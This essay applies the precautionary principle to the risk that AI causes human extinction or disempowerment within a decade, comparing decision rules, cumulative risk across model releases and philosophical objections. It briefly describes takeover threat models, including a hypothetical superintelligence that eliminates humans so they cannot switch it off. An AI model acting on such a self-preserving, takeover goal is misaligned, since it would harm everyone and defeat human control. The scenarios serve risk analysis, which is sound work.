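# Applying the precautionary principle to near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction from AI

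## What the precautionary principle says and which AI risks are at issue

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with threats that are serious but uncertain. These rules allow decision-makers to take protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur, and some require it. The principle entered environmental law around 1970 and later spread to food safety, public health and the control of new technologies. Ethicists have also applied it to artificial intelligence, as Munthe noted in *Precautionary Principle* (2020), a survey of the debate.

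The risk at issue is that AI systems will kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future from humans, within about a decade. Experts disagree about whether this could happen and how probable it is. Ministers and company boards have to decide whether to act despite this disagreement.

### From *Vorsorge* to Rio and Wingspread

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, care taken in advance. The West German federal government set out the idea in its first environment programme (Bundesregierung, 1971). In the introduction, the interior minister wrote that environmental protection must prevent damage through *Vorsorge* and planning, not just react to it. Bobbert (2025) traces the principle's rise in German policy during that decade partly to air pollution, which was killing forests. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act came slightly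 earlier, in 1969. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the act did not require authorities to demonstrate that an impact would occur. A risk that was not too remote could justify protective measures or a ban. Aronson found in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* that the idea began to appear in English-language documents in 1982.

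German law distinguishes precaution from the older duty to avert danger. The German Environment Agency's *Precautionary principle* (2021) attributes the difference to what the state knows. If damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability, the state must prevent it. Precaution starts earlier, when knowledge is incomplete but the findings so far give cause for concern. The state can then act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the suspected risk has to refute those indications. The response has to be proportionate, and can be anything from a demand for information to a ban.

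The best-known international wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It asks states to apply a "precautionary approach" according to their capabilities, and says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises the triple negative in this principle (a *lack* of certainty shall *not* be a reason for *postponing*). Because of this wording, the principle rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government that postpones a measure because it costs too much has not violated the text.

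The second wording came six years later from a private meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists 32 participants from the United States, Canada and Europe, including scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. They stated that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and called for an open and democratic process that examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

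Wingspread is thus stronger than Rio in its verb and its burden of proof. It is also broader, because it omits the word "serious" and the condition that measures be cost-effective. It has less authority, because it came from a gathering of individuals rather than a conference of states. Critics object to both the weak and strong wordings, in what Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* calls the dilemma objection. They argue that the weak reading is trivial, because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty, and that the strong reading is incoherent, because precautions carry their own risks and the principle would therefore forbid them too. Anyone who applies a version of the principle to AI has to answer this objection.

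### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The OECD reports that scholars have counted at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle. Most of them combine a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Steel credits this structure to earlier analyses by Per Sandin, Neil Manson and Arie Trouwborst, and Trouwborst calls the three parts a "tripod". Such definitions have the form "If an activity might cause harm of kind *H*, and the evidence that it might do so reaches level *K*, then take measure *R*."

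Under the Rio Declaration, the harm (*H*) must be serious or irreversible. The evidence (*K*) can fall short of full certainty, though the declaration doesn't say how far short. The remedy (*R*) is cost-effective measures, which states may not postpone because of uncertainty alone. Almost everyone would agree that human extinction from AI meets the harm condition. Most of the argument is about how much evidence should be enough, and whether the remedy should be a duty to report, a safety test or a halt to development.

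Hans Jonas's version of the precautionary principle shows why the principle needs a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of a threat is required. In 1979 Jonas, a German philosopher, proposed an absolute or near-absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however improbable. Munthe objects that every available option carries some slight risk of that kind, so the ban forbids everything and gives no guidance. Drawing on the work of a UNESCO commission, the OECD sets a minimum standard that excludes hypothetical effects and imaginary risks and requires a scientific examination before the principle is applied. The European Environment Agency prefers to set the required strength of evidence case by case, after weighing the pros and cons of acting and of not acting. This approach is more flexible, but it also gives decision-makers more room to reach the answer that suits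 them.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists sort situations by how much the decision-maker knows, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three kinds. Under risk, the possible outcomes are known and each has a probability. Under uncertainty, the outcomes are known, but their probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown.

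The standard tool for risk is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a small example. Suppose a language model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000. The expected value of the liability is

0.01 × (−$500,000) + 0.99 × $0 = −$5,000 per consultation.

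A clinic that reasons this way will use the model only if it brings in more than $5,000 of benefit each time.

Now suppose the clinic knows only that the error rate is between 0.1% and 10%. This is uncertainty, and the expected cost could be anything from $500 to $50,000. The clinic can still do the calculation, but the result no longer determines what it should decide. If the model could also do harm in some way that nobody at the clinic has thought of, the clinic is in partial ignorance, and the calculation leaves that harm out.

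AI catastrophe is mostly a case of uncertainty, because people can name the outcomes they fear but cannot give them precise probabilities. It also involves some ignorance, because they may have missed some of the ways those outcomes could come about. The OECD regards ordinary risk management as sufficient when harm can be quantified and a society has already settled how much protection it wants. The precautionary principle is for the remaining cases. There are several rival rules for making decisions in those cases, including maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome.

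The word "risk" also has looser uses. Kasirzadeh finds at least four in the literature: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. In "existential risk", the word usually means the unwanted event, so calling something an existential risk does not specify how probable it is.

### Extinction and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Disempowerment is the permanent, severe loss of humanity's ability to direct its own future, which can happen even while people live in comfort. The paper treats an irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate outcome, but it can be grouped with disempowerment because survivors who could never rebuild would also have lost control of their future. "Catastrophe" is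 a convenient word for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI.

A financial crash, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not meet these definitions if people survive and can recover. Human populations are dispersed and live in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems, human influence erodes, and people lose any realistic means of taking the decisions back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment if people can reverse it, as when a government lets software allocate its budget but can switch back the next year.

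For precaution, how a catastrophe happens matters as much as what it consists of. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two causal pathways. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event either ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems over years, until these systems collapse under a further shock that a stronger society would have withstood.

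Kasirzadeh's illustration of the accumulative pathway is set in 2040. In that scenario, synthetic media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these is an existential event. Although 2040 is slightly beyond a ten-year horizon, the unmanaged deployment behind the economic damage begins in the late 2020s, so it could become too late to prevent such an outcome well before it occurs.

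Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route, which does not require AI systems to coordinate to seize power. They argue that institutions respond to human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI displaces people, that dependence weakens, and so do the feedback mechanisms that kept institutions useful to people. The resulting disempowerment could be global and permanent. It might end in extinction, because institutions would have less and less reason to supply the resources people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts and notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. If progress stalled, both accounts would be much weaker.

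A decisive event might give little usable warning, so precautions against it have to be in place beforehand. Accumulating harms do give warning, but each may look too minor to count as "serious or irreversible damage" in the Rio sense. Regulators who assess one product at a time could therefore approve every step towards a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total.

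### Why AI strains the principle

Precaution normally works together with learning. A regulator restricts a substance provisionally, studies it, then relaxes or tightens the restriction. If the first decision was too lax, a later one can limit the damage. With tobacco, according to the European Environment Agency, more than 40 years of research and public debate passed before knowledge about smoking and lung cancer led to protection of the public, but millions of lives could still be saved afterwards. Mistakes that lead to human extinction or disempowerment cannot be corrected this way, because people would be either dead or, by definition, unable to correct them.

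There are also no past cases to learn from. The European Environment Agency recounts that regulators acted quickly on vinyl chloride and two other chemicals once they had four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. Human extinction can happen only once, so regulators cannot learn from early cases of it. Kasirzadeh warns that data for unprecedented risks may be scarce or unreliable, which weakens any numerical estimate. Incidents with existing AI systems, including several in 2026, provide evidence about single steps in a pathway to disempowerment or extinction, but not about the whole pathway. However, some ignorance about new technologies results from choices about what research to fund. The agency found that over two decades the European Union spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying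 their hazards.

The benefits at stake are large, and precaution could delay or reduce them. Munthe uses the term "price of precaution" for the fact that preventing a risk has downsides and risks of its own, just as neglecting one does. For example, a delay in AI development could postpone new medicines, and some people would die waiting for them. Past cases don't offer a simple lesson about how to strike this balance. The OECD recalls that railways met fierce opposition in early nineteenth-century England and then improved food supply and life expectancy. The opponents looked wrong after a hundred years, but after two hundred, with fossil fuels warming the climate, their broader fear of far-reaching and unpredictable consequences looks less foolish.

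Competition among developers adds a difficulty that most environmental cases lack. A country that bans a pesticide protects its own fields whatever its neighbours do. But a company that holds back a dangerous AI system bears the whole burden of restraint, while a rival may release something similar and expose everyone, including that company. Sienicki and Sienicki list competitive deployment among the ways a catastrophe could begin, alongside misaligned systems, human misuse and failures inside organisations. Judging a precaution therefore depends partly on its effect on rivals. A halt by one developer could reduce the danger a great deal if others follow, but very little otherwise.

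### Who decides, and in what order

Four kinds of people face the decision. A minister decides whether to propose legislation or seek an international agreement, and acts for a state that may have legal duties to protect its population. A regulator applies existing powers to a particular company or system. The board of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, decides whether to train or release the next one. It usually has better information than anyone outside the company and a financial interest in the decision. An outside assessor examines the company's evidence and tells the minister, regulator or board whether it supports the company's conclusion.

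All four face the same questions. They choose a version of the principle, define the activity and period they are judging, and test whether the threat is credible. They then estimate its probability, set the thresholds for requiring precautions, and work out how much to spend. After that, they decide whether development should proceed, slow down or stop, choose measures in proportion to the threat, assign the burden of proof, and set the terms for reviewing the decision.

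## Choose a version of the principle

Two people who agree on every fact about AI can reach opposite decisions if they apply different versions of the precautionary principle. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, warn that having many wordings, which can support very different decisions, invites suspicions of arbitrariness. A minister or board that chooses and announces a version before studying the evidence is harder to accuse of picking a convenient one.

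### Weak, moderate and strong readings

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar sort the existing formulations by strength. A weak version allows precautions despite uncertainty about a threat but doesn't require them. A moderate version treats the possibility of severe and irreversible damage as a reason to take precautions, and decision-makers weigh that reason against others. Most formulations in legal texts are moderate. A strong version requires measures, normally prohibitions, whenever severe damage is possible, whatever their drawbacks and however unlikely the damage. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar count the Wingspread statement as strong, although its text leaves open how drastic the measures should be.

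Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a new AI model. Under the weak version of the principle, the board may not justify the release merely by saying that nobody has proved the model dangerous, but it may release the model for any other reason. Under the strong version, it may not release any model that could possibly cause a catastrophe. The other versions fall between these two and are attempts to specify when a possible harm should decide the matter.

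### Maximin, minimax regret and expected value

Some rules from decision theory work without probabilities. One is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950 and which considers only the worst outcome of each option. Another is minimax regret, which compares each option with the best that the decision-maker could have done in the same circumstances. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the regret of action *c* in state of the world *s* as

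regret(*c*, *s*) = max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *w* is the resulting welfare and *d* ranges over all the available actions. The decision-maker finds the largest regret of each action, then picks the action for which that figure is smallest.

Suppose a government can either let frontier AI development proceed or pause it for some years. The scores in this table are illustrative: −1,000 for catastrophe, +100 for the full benefits of safe AI, and +20 for the smaller benefits of a world that has paused.

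| Illustrative scores | AI dangerous, pause works | AI dangerous, pause fails | AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Pause | +20 | −1,000 | +20 |

Maximin ranks the two options equally, because the worst outcome of each is −1,000. The pause prevents a catastrophe in one of the two dangerous states, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the pause fails in the other.

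Minimax regret favours the pause. If AI is dangerous and a pause would have worked, the regret of proceeding is 20 − (−1,000) = 1,020. If AI is safe, the regret of pausing is 100 − 20 = 80. If the pause fails, both options end in catastrophe, so the regret is zero for both. The largest regret is therefore 1,020 for proceeding and 80 for pausing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Chisholm and Clarke (1993) with the general point that minimax regret supports even precautions that may not work, provided the damage without them could be large enough.

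Calculating expected value requires probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous, and suppose that a pause is sure to work. Proceeding then has an expected value of −1,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 1,100*p*, and pausing has a value of 20. The pause is better when *p* is above 80/1,100, or about 7.3%. If a pause works only with probability *q* when AI is dangerous, the pause is better when *p* is above 80/(80 + 1,020*q*). This threshold is about 13.6% if the pause has a 50% chance of working, and about 44% if it has a 10% chance.

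Minimax regret ignores these differences, and would favour the pause even if it had one chance in a thousand of working. This makes the rule attractive when nobody can defend a figure for *p* or *q*, but it wastes information when people know something about them. The result also depends on the scores. If safe AI were worth more than 1,040 instead of 100, the regret of pausing would exceed 1,020 and the rule would favour proceeding. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but minimax regret needs a numerical score for each, and people disagree about how many times worse extinction is than a delayed technology.

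The result also depends on which states are listed. Someone could add a state in which proceeding would have been safe, but a pause lets a careless rival take the lead and cause a catastrophe. The regret of pausing in that state is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so minimax regret now favours proceeding. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a test for which states are credible enough to include.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) extends minimax regret to unlisted surprises. The decision-maker adds a residual state for them, gives it a weight, and sets a bound on how much worse the risky option could turn out there than the safe one. Precaution follows if the weight times the bound exceeds the largest weighted regret of the safe option in the listed states. In the original table, that regret is 80 if the listed states have full weight, so a residual state with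 a weight of 0.1 would justify a pause if proceeding could turn out more than 800 points worse there. The method makes the guess about surprises explicit but no more accurate.

Maximin and minimax regret can contradict each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed this with the example of a dying lake, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical harms land animals that drink the water, which scores −5, and the death of the lake scores −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

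Suppose a catastrophe scores −1,000 if AI development proceeds, but −1,001 if it follows a failed pause, because people also gave up some benefits beforehand. Maximin would then favour proceeding. The same problem arises for almost any precaution that gives up some benefits and might fail, so maximin needs restrictions before it can guide decisions about AI.

### Gardiner's restricted maximin

Few people defend maximin as a general rule. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of its main critics, calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most cases because it is likely to reduce well-being (*Maximin*, 2020). He notes in a later paper that maximin would ban a technology that could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million (*'We simply do not know'*, 2024).

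In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under conditions that he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four:

- Decision-makers have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

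Steel words the conditions more strictly, requiring the precaution to guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen and to sacrifice very little. Gardiner's example is a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or being shot, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds and doesn't much need the extra $50 should take B.

**Unreliable probabilities.** Sunstein suggests that there is no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. He also thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually defend a range, such as 1% to 5%. With the illustrative scores, a fully reliable pause becomes worthwhile at 7.3%. A range of 1% to 5% is entirely below that threshold, so expected value would be enough to decide against the pause, without maximin.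 Expected value would not settle the question if the range were 1% to 20%. AI therefore meets this condition if the credible range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold.

**Little interest in the gains.** AI fits this condition badly. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner applies the condition loosely. He thinks climate policy meets it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable and modest beside the possible damage. On that comparative reading, a short delay to AI might qualify, but a permanent ban almost certainly would not. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction is a plausible example, but this reading makes the size of the gains irrelevant, and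 so comes close to the absolute ban that Munthe rejects in Jonas.

**Unacceptable outcomes and a secure alternative.** Extinction and permanent disempowerment are unacceptable on nearly any view. But maximin is worth following because it guarantees a tolerable minimum, which most precautions against AI cannot do. A company that stops work guarantees nothing if its rivals continue. A verified worldwide halt would come closer, though it would have to last until researchers had made AI safe. Testing models before release helps only if the tests detect the danger.

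**Realistic outcomes.** The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that all scholars of the principle seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. Whether AI catastrophe is a realistic possibility depends on evidence about how it could happen, and judging this requires a separate test.

So Gardiner's principle doesn't require a pause in AI development. It supports reliable measures that require little sacrifice, and few of those are available. Gardiner offers the principle as a core to extend to harder cases, but Steel doubts this can work. Many decision rules recommend the same action in easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow when Gardiner's conditions don't hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the starting point, arguing that several practices from navigation capture people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's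 principle does.

Sunstein also points out that a society may face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it follows maximin, it could exhaust its resources on the first and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He still accepts worst-case reasoning in some situations, and thinks it makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require too much sacrifice. He concludes that strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability are reasonable when it would be unwise to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples.

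### A separate rule for ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that the precautionary principle should replace cost-benefit analysis only for risks of ruin, meaning losses from which a whole system cannot recover. They would bar any action suspected of carrying such a risk unless it is nearly certain to be safe.

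Taleb and colleagues base their argument on repetition. If each repetition of an action independently has a probability *r* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* repetitions is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. When *r* is one in ten thousand, a figure they use as an example, the probability of ruin passes 50% after about 6,900 repetitions. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

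This argument is weaker over a single decade. Suppose that companies release 50 frontier models in ten years, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The cumulative probability is about 4.9%, which is alarming, but a catastrophe would be far from inevitable. The argument also assumes that the risk does not shrink quickly. If each release carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 0.1%, the total could never exceed 0.2%. The risk per release could also rise as models become more capable, and the total would then grow faster than it would at a constant risk.

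Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever. Any chance of an infinite loss is then an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But the same is true of any chance that a precaution fails. If −∞ replaces −1,000 in the illustrative table, proceeding and pausing both have an expected value of −∞. Even a measure that cut the probability of extinction from 50% to 0.1% would appear worthless. To compare imperfect precautions, a decision-maker has to treat catastrophe as a very large but finite loss or compare the probabilities directly.

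The rule has limits meant to prevent paralysis. Crossing the road is dangerous, but the harm does not spread to everyone else, so ordinary risk management is enough. By the same reasoning, Taleb and colleagues leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis but call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably. Sunstein thinks genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example of a catastrophic threat. A test that depends mainly on how far harm could spread can rule out a technology on little evidence that the harm will occur. Harm from AI could spread in the way that worries Taleb and colleagues, because copies of one model run in many places and share the same faults.

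Taleb and colleagues' most useful point for AI is that doubt about forecasts of catastrophe strengthens the case for precaution, although critics often cite unreliable models as a reason against it. They argue that greater uncertainty widens the range of outcomes in both directions, and that unexpectedly good outcomes cannot compensate for ruin. If they are right, a developer who says that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do has given a reason for more caution. They also warn that adding an intervention to a complex system can create new dangers, so it is often wiser to remove the source of the threat. For AI, that favours stopping a dangerous training run over deploying one AI system to guard another.

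### The dilemma objection

Sunstein argues both parts of the dilemma objection, that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. The title of his Cato Institute article, *Paralyzing Principle*, refers to the second part. He takes a strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Applied to AI, such a principle would forbid both further development and a pause, since a pause might let a less careful country take the lead or leave people without a tool that could have stopped a pandemic.

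This version of the principle is not trivial, because it rules out an argument that people actually use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many cases in which opponents of regulation used the lack of conclusive proof as a reason for delay, even though there was already some evidence of harm. Steel examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild and easily reversible, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin in the United States. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that opponents of AI regulation also use uncertainty to dismiss calls for urgent action. However, the principle still doesn't tell a regulator which measure to adopt.

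One common answer to the charge of incoherence is a de minimis clause, which tells decision-makers to ignore risks below a fixed level of probability or evidence. Steel shows that even with this clause, the principle can forbid every option. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.1%, that continuing to develop AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that a pause carries a 0.5% risk because a careless rival might take the lead. Both risks exceed the threshold, so the principle forbids both options, although continuing is ten times as dangerous as pausing.

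Steel also rejects the suggestion that a precaution should be judged only by its effect on the danger it targets. A hospital that gives every surgical patient antibiotics to prevent infection cannot ignore the resistant bacteria this may produce. A government that imposes a regulation is acting, and may cause harm by doing so. The suggestion therefore cannot be defended by saying that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it.

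### Resnik's reasonable measures and Steel's proportionality

The philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle avoids paralysis by requiring only reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because the hypothesis is coherent, explains a good deal, or resembles something that has happened before. Plausibility is different from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never materialise. To judge whether a response is reasonable, Resnik asks whether it is effective, proportionate, realistic about the threat, cost-effective and consistent with how people treat other threats.

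A board could apply this version to AI without agreeing on any numbers. It would ask whether researchers can describe a plausible route to catastrophe, then look for measures that would block that route at a sensible cost. But deciding what is "reasonable" takes a great deal of judgement. One board could decide that testing its models is reasonable and a pause is not, another could decide the opposite, and Resnik's criteria might not show that either was wrong.

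Steel defines proportionality more exactly, as consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Steel's example of a failure of consistency is preventive war. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. A further rule limits both requirements by forbidding uncertainty as a reason for endless delay.

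To apply this to AI, a regulator first sets a safety target, such as no AI catastrophe within the next decade, and treats failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that it can apply consistently. In the example where development carries a 5% risk and the pause a 0.5% risk, a standard of "any possibility" or a threshold of 0.1% would forbid both. A threshold of 1% would restrict development and allow the pause. If the pause carried a 6% risk, no threshold would work, because any threshold low enough to restrict development would also rule out the pause. The regulator would then need a different precaution, perhaps a safety test for every developer. The percentages stand in for strengths of evidence, which Steel does not require anyone to express as numbers.

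This answers the charge of incoherence, because the standard of evidence can change with the case. It also requires supporters of a pause to examine the dangers of pausing as carefully as those of AI. But consistency alone is a crude test. At a threshold of 1%, precautions that carry risks of 0.9% and 0.01% both pass, and efficiency would favour the riskier one if it cost less. A regulator should therefore compare the remaining risks as well as the costs.

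### What speaks for each version in the case of AI

The weak version has the broadest support and requires the least. A minister can use it immediately to reject the argument that government should wait for proof, and it fits the wording states adopted at Rio. It works best as a minimum standard for debate, alongside a version that helps ministers choose between measures.

The case for a strong version rests on consent. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss an argument by Petrenko and McArthur that someone may play Russian roulette with their own life but not with the life of a person who hasn't agreed to it, however small the chance of death. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill or disempower have no say in what developers build. Supporters of the rival "proactionary" principle counter that uncertainty gives as much reason for hope as for fear, and that people learn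 from their mistakes. The argument about learning is weak where a mistake could be final, but the large benefits innovation can bring still count against bans based on a bare possibility of harm.

Gardiner's restricted maximin is hard to dispute where it applies, so it can support inexpensive measures that reliably remove a particular danger. Minimax regret suits a government that faces wide disagreement about probabilities and doubts whether its precautions will work, because it counts lost benefits as well as disasters. The ruin argument is strongest against a policy of accepting one small risk after another, and it gives a developer reason to add up the risk across a whole series of models.

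Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst case should also know why. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes a dislike of unknown probabilities from a dislike of bad outcomes as such. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities can become less cautious as estimates become more precise, while someone who dislikes bad outcomes as such would remain cautious even if the probability of catastrophe were known exactly.

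Resnik's version is the easiest for a board to use when it has some evidence but no agreed numbers. Steel's is the best general guide for ministers and regulators, because precautions against AI can carry serious risks and his version includes a direct test for this. Users still need to define clearly the activity they are judging because, as the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) points out, the principle can permit each decision to deploy an AI system and yet call for caution about all of them together.

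## Define the activity and the period being judged

Suppose that each release of a frontier AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a government requires precautions whenever the probability reaches 1%. If the government judges one release at a time, the rule never applies. But a company that releases two models a year makes 20 releases in a decade, and five such companies make 100. If the releases are independent, Taleb and colleagues' formula for repeated risks gives a cumulative probability of about 2% for the company and 9.5% for the industry. The total passes 1% at the eleventh release, so the rule requires precautions if the government judges all of the company's releases together, or all of the industry's. If the threshold were 5%, the rule would apply only if the government judged the whole industry. Neither the Rio nor the Wingspread wording specifies how many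 acts to judge together.

### Thoma's problem of cumulative risk

Precautionary principles tell people to reduce or give up an activity when its possible harm passes some threshold of likelihood and severity. Much of their appeal is that they seem to stop people from putting off action on risks that are hard to quantify. But Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that in most of the cases these principles are meant for, the risk builds up over many acts that each fall short of the threshold. A principle that judges acts separately can therefore permit every step towards a danger that it would forbid as a whole. To be effective, it has to constrain a series of decisions over time, and the usual wordings lack the structure for that.

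Thoma adds that applying a principle to the whole series can also lead to procrastination. One reason is that the threshold is vague, so nobody can tell which release makes the total risk intolerable, and one more never seems to make the difference. The other is that people ignore past risks. After ten releases without a catastrophe, their risk has passed, and the eleventh has the same 0.1% chance of catastrophe as the first. A board that considers only its next release has no more reason to stop than it had at the start.

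A partial answer is to assess the risk over the next ten years at every decision. If the industry keeps releasing ten models a year, that period always contains about 100 releases and a 9.5% risk, so nobody has to count dangers that have passed. The window has to move forward with each decision, because if it ended on a fixed date, the remaining risk would fall below 1% once ten releases were left, and the rule would stop applying. The forecast also has to include models that companies haven't announced. Otherwise a company could stay below 1% by submitting plans for five models at a time, with a total risk of 0.5% per plan.

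Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that rewording the principle won't easily remove the problem. A rule that overlooks catastrophic risks below a fixed threshold, and allows some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, can approve each chemical in a set individually but forbid the set as a whole, even when the chemicals don't interact.

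A rule that ignores small *increases* in risk does worse, because it can rank options in a circle. Suppose benefits can outweigh an increase in risk only if it is below 0.5 percentage points. Model B is 0.4 points riskier than model A but more useful, so a regulator prefers B. Model C is 0.4 points riskier than B and more useful still, so the regulator prefers C. But C is 0.8 points riskier than A, so the rule ranks A above C. Stefánsson's proofs rely only on comparisons of likelihood, so a regulator can't avoid the problem by replacing percentages with words such as "plausible". With a fixed threshold, the regulator could avoid the conflict by evaluating everything it will ever consider at once, but Stefánsson regards this as impossible in practice.

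### Vredenburgh's application to AI

Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's paper *AI Survival Stories*. *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI is developed, its goals might not lead it to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Vredenburgh asks whether politicians who follow the precautionary principle would ever choose the ban.

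Vredenburgh argues that a politician who considers one new AI system will see a tiny risk and large benefits for medicine, public services and economic growth, but would see a reason for caution if they considered every decision to develop and deploy advanced AI together. This is true even of abrupt disasters, because each slightly more capable system adds to the total probability that some system ends humanity. Since the judgments conflict, no option is best at every scope, whether politicians consider one decision or many. Vredenburgh concludes that culture and other outside factors will determine which scope they choose, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic.

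Cappelen and colleagues are more hopeful that a serious accident would lead to a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating its victims as a mere means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to prompt a ban without being a catastrophe. If risks accumulate gradually, such an accident may not happen in time. Before the financial crisis, for example, overstretched banks could borrow from one another, so their weakness didn't lead to stricter regulation.

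Her account of the conflict seems right, but judging the whole series of releases is better than judging one, because it covers that release and all the others. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society is accepting risk from all the companies collectively. The sensible scope is the widest set of acts that the decision-maker can influence. For a minister, that is the national industry and whatever can be influenced through diplomacy. For a board, it is the company's whole programme, including models it trains and uses internally but never releases. Her pessimism about politics is still justified, however, because nothing compels a politician to take the wider view.

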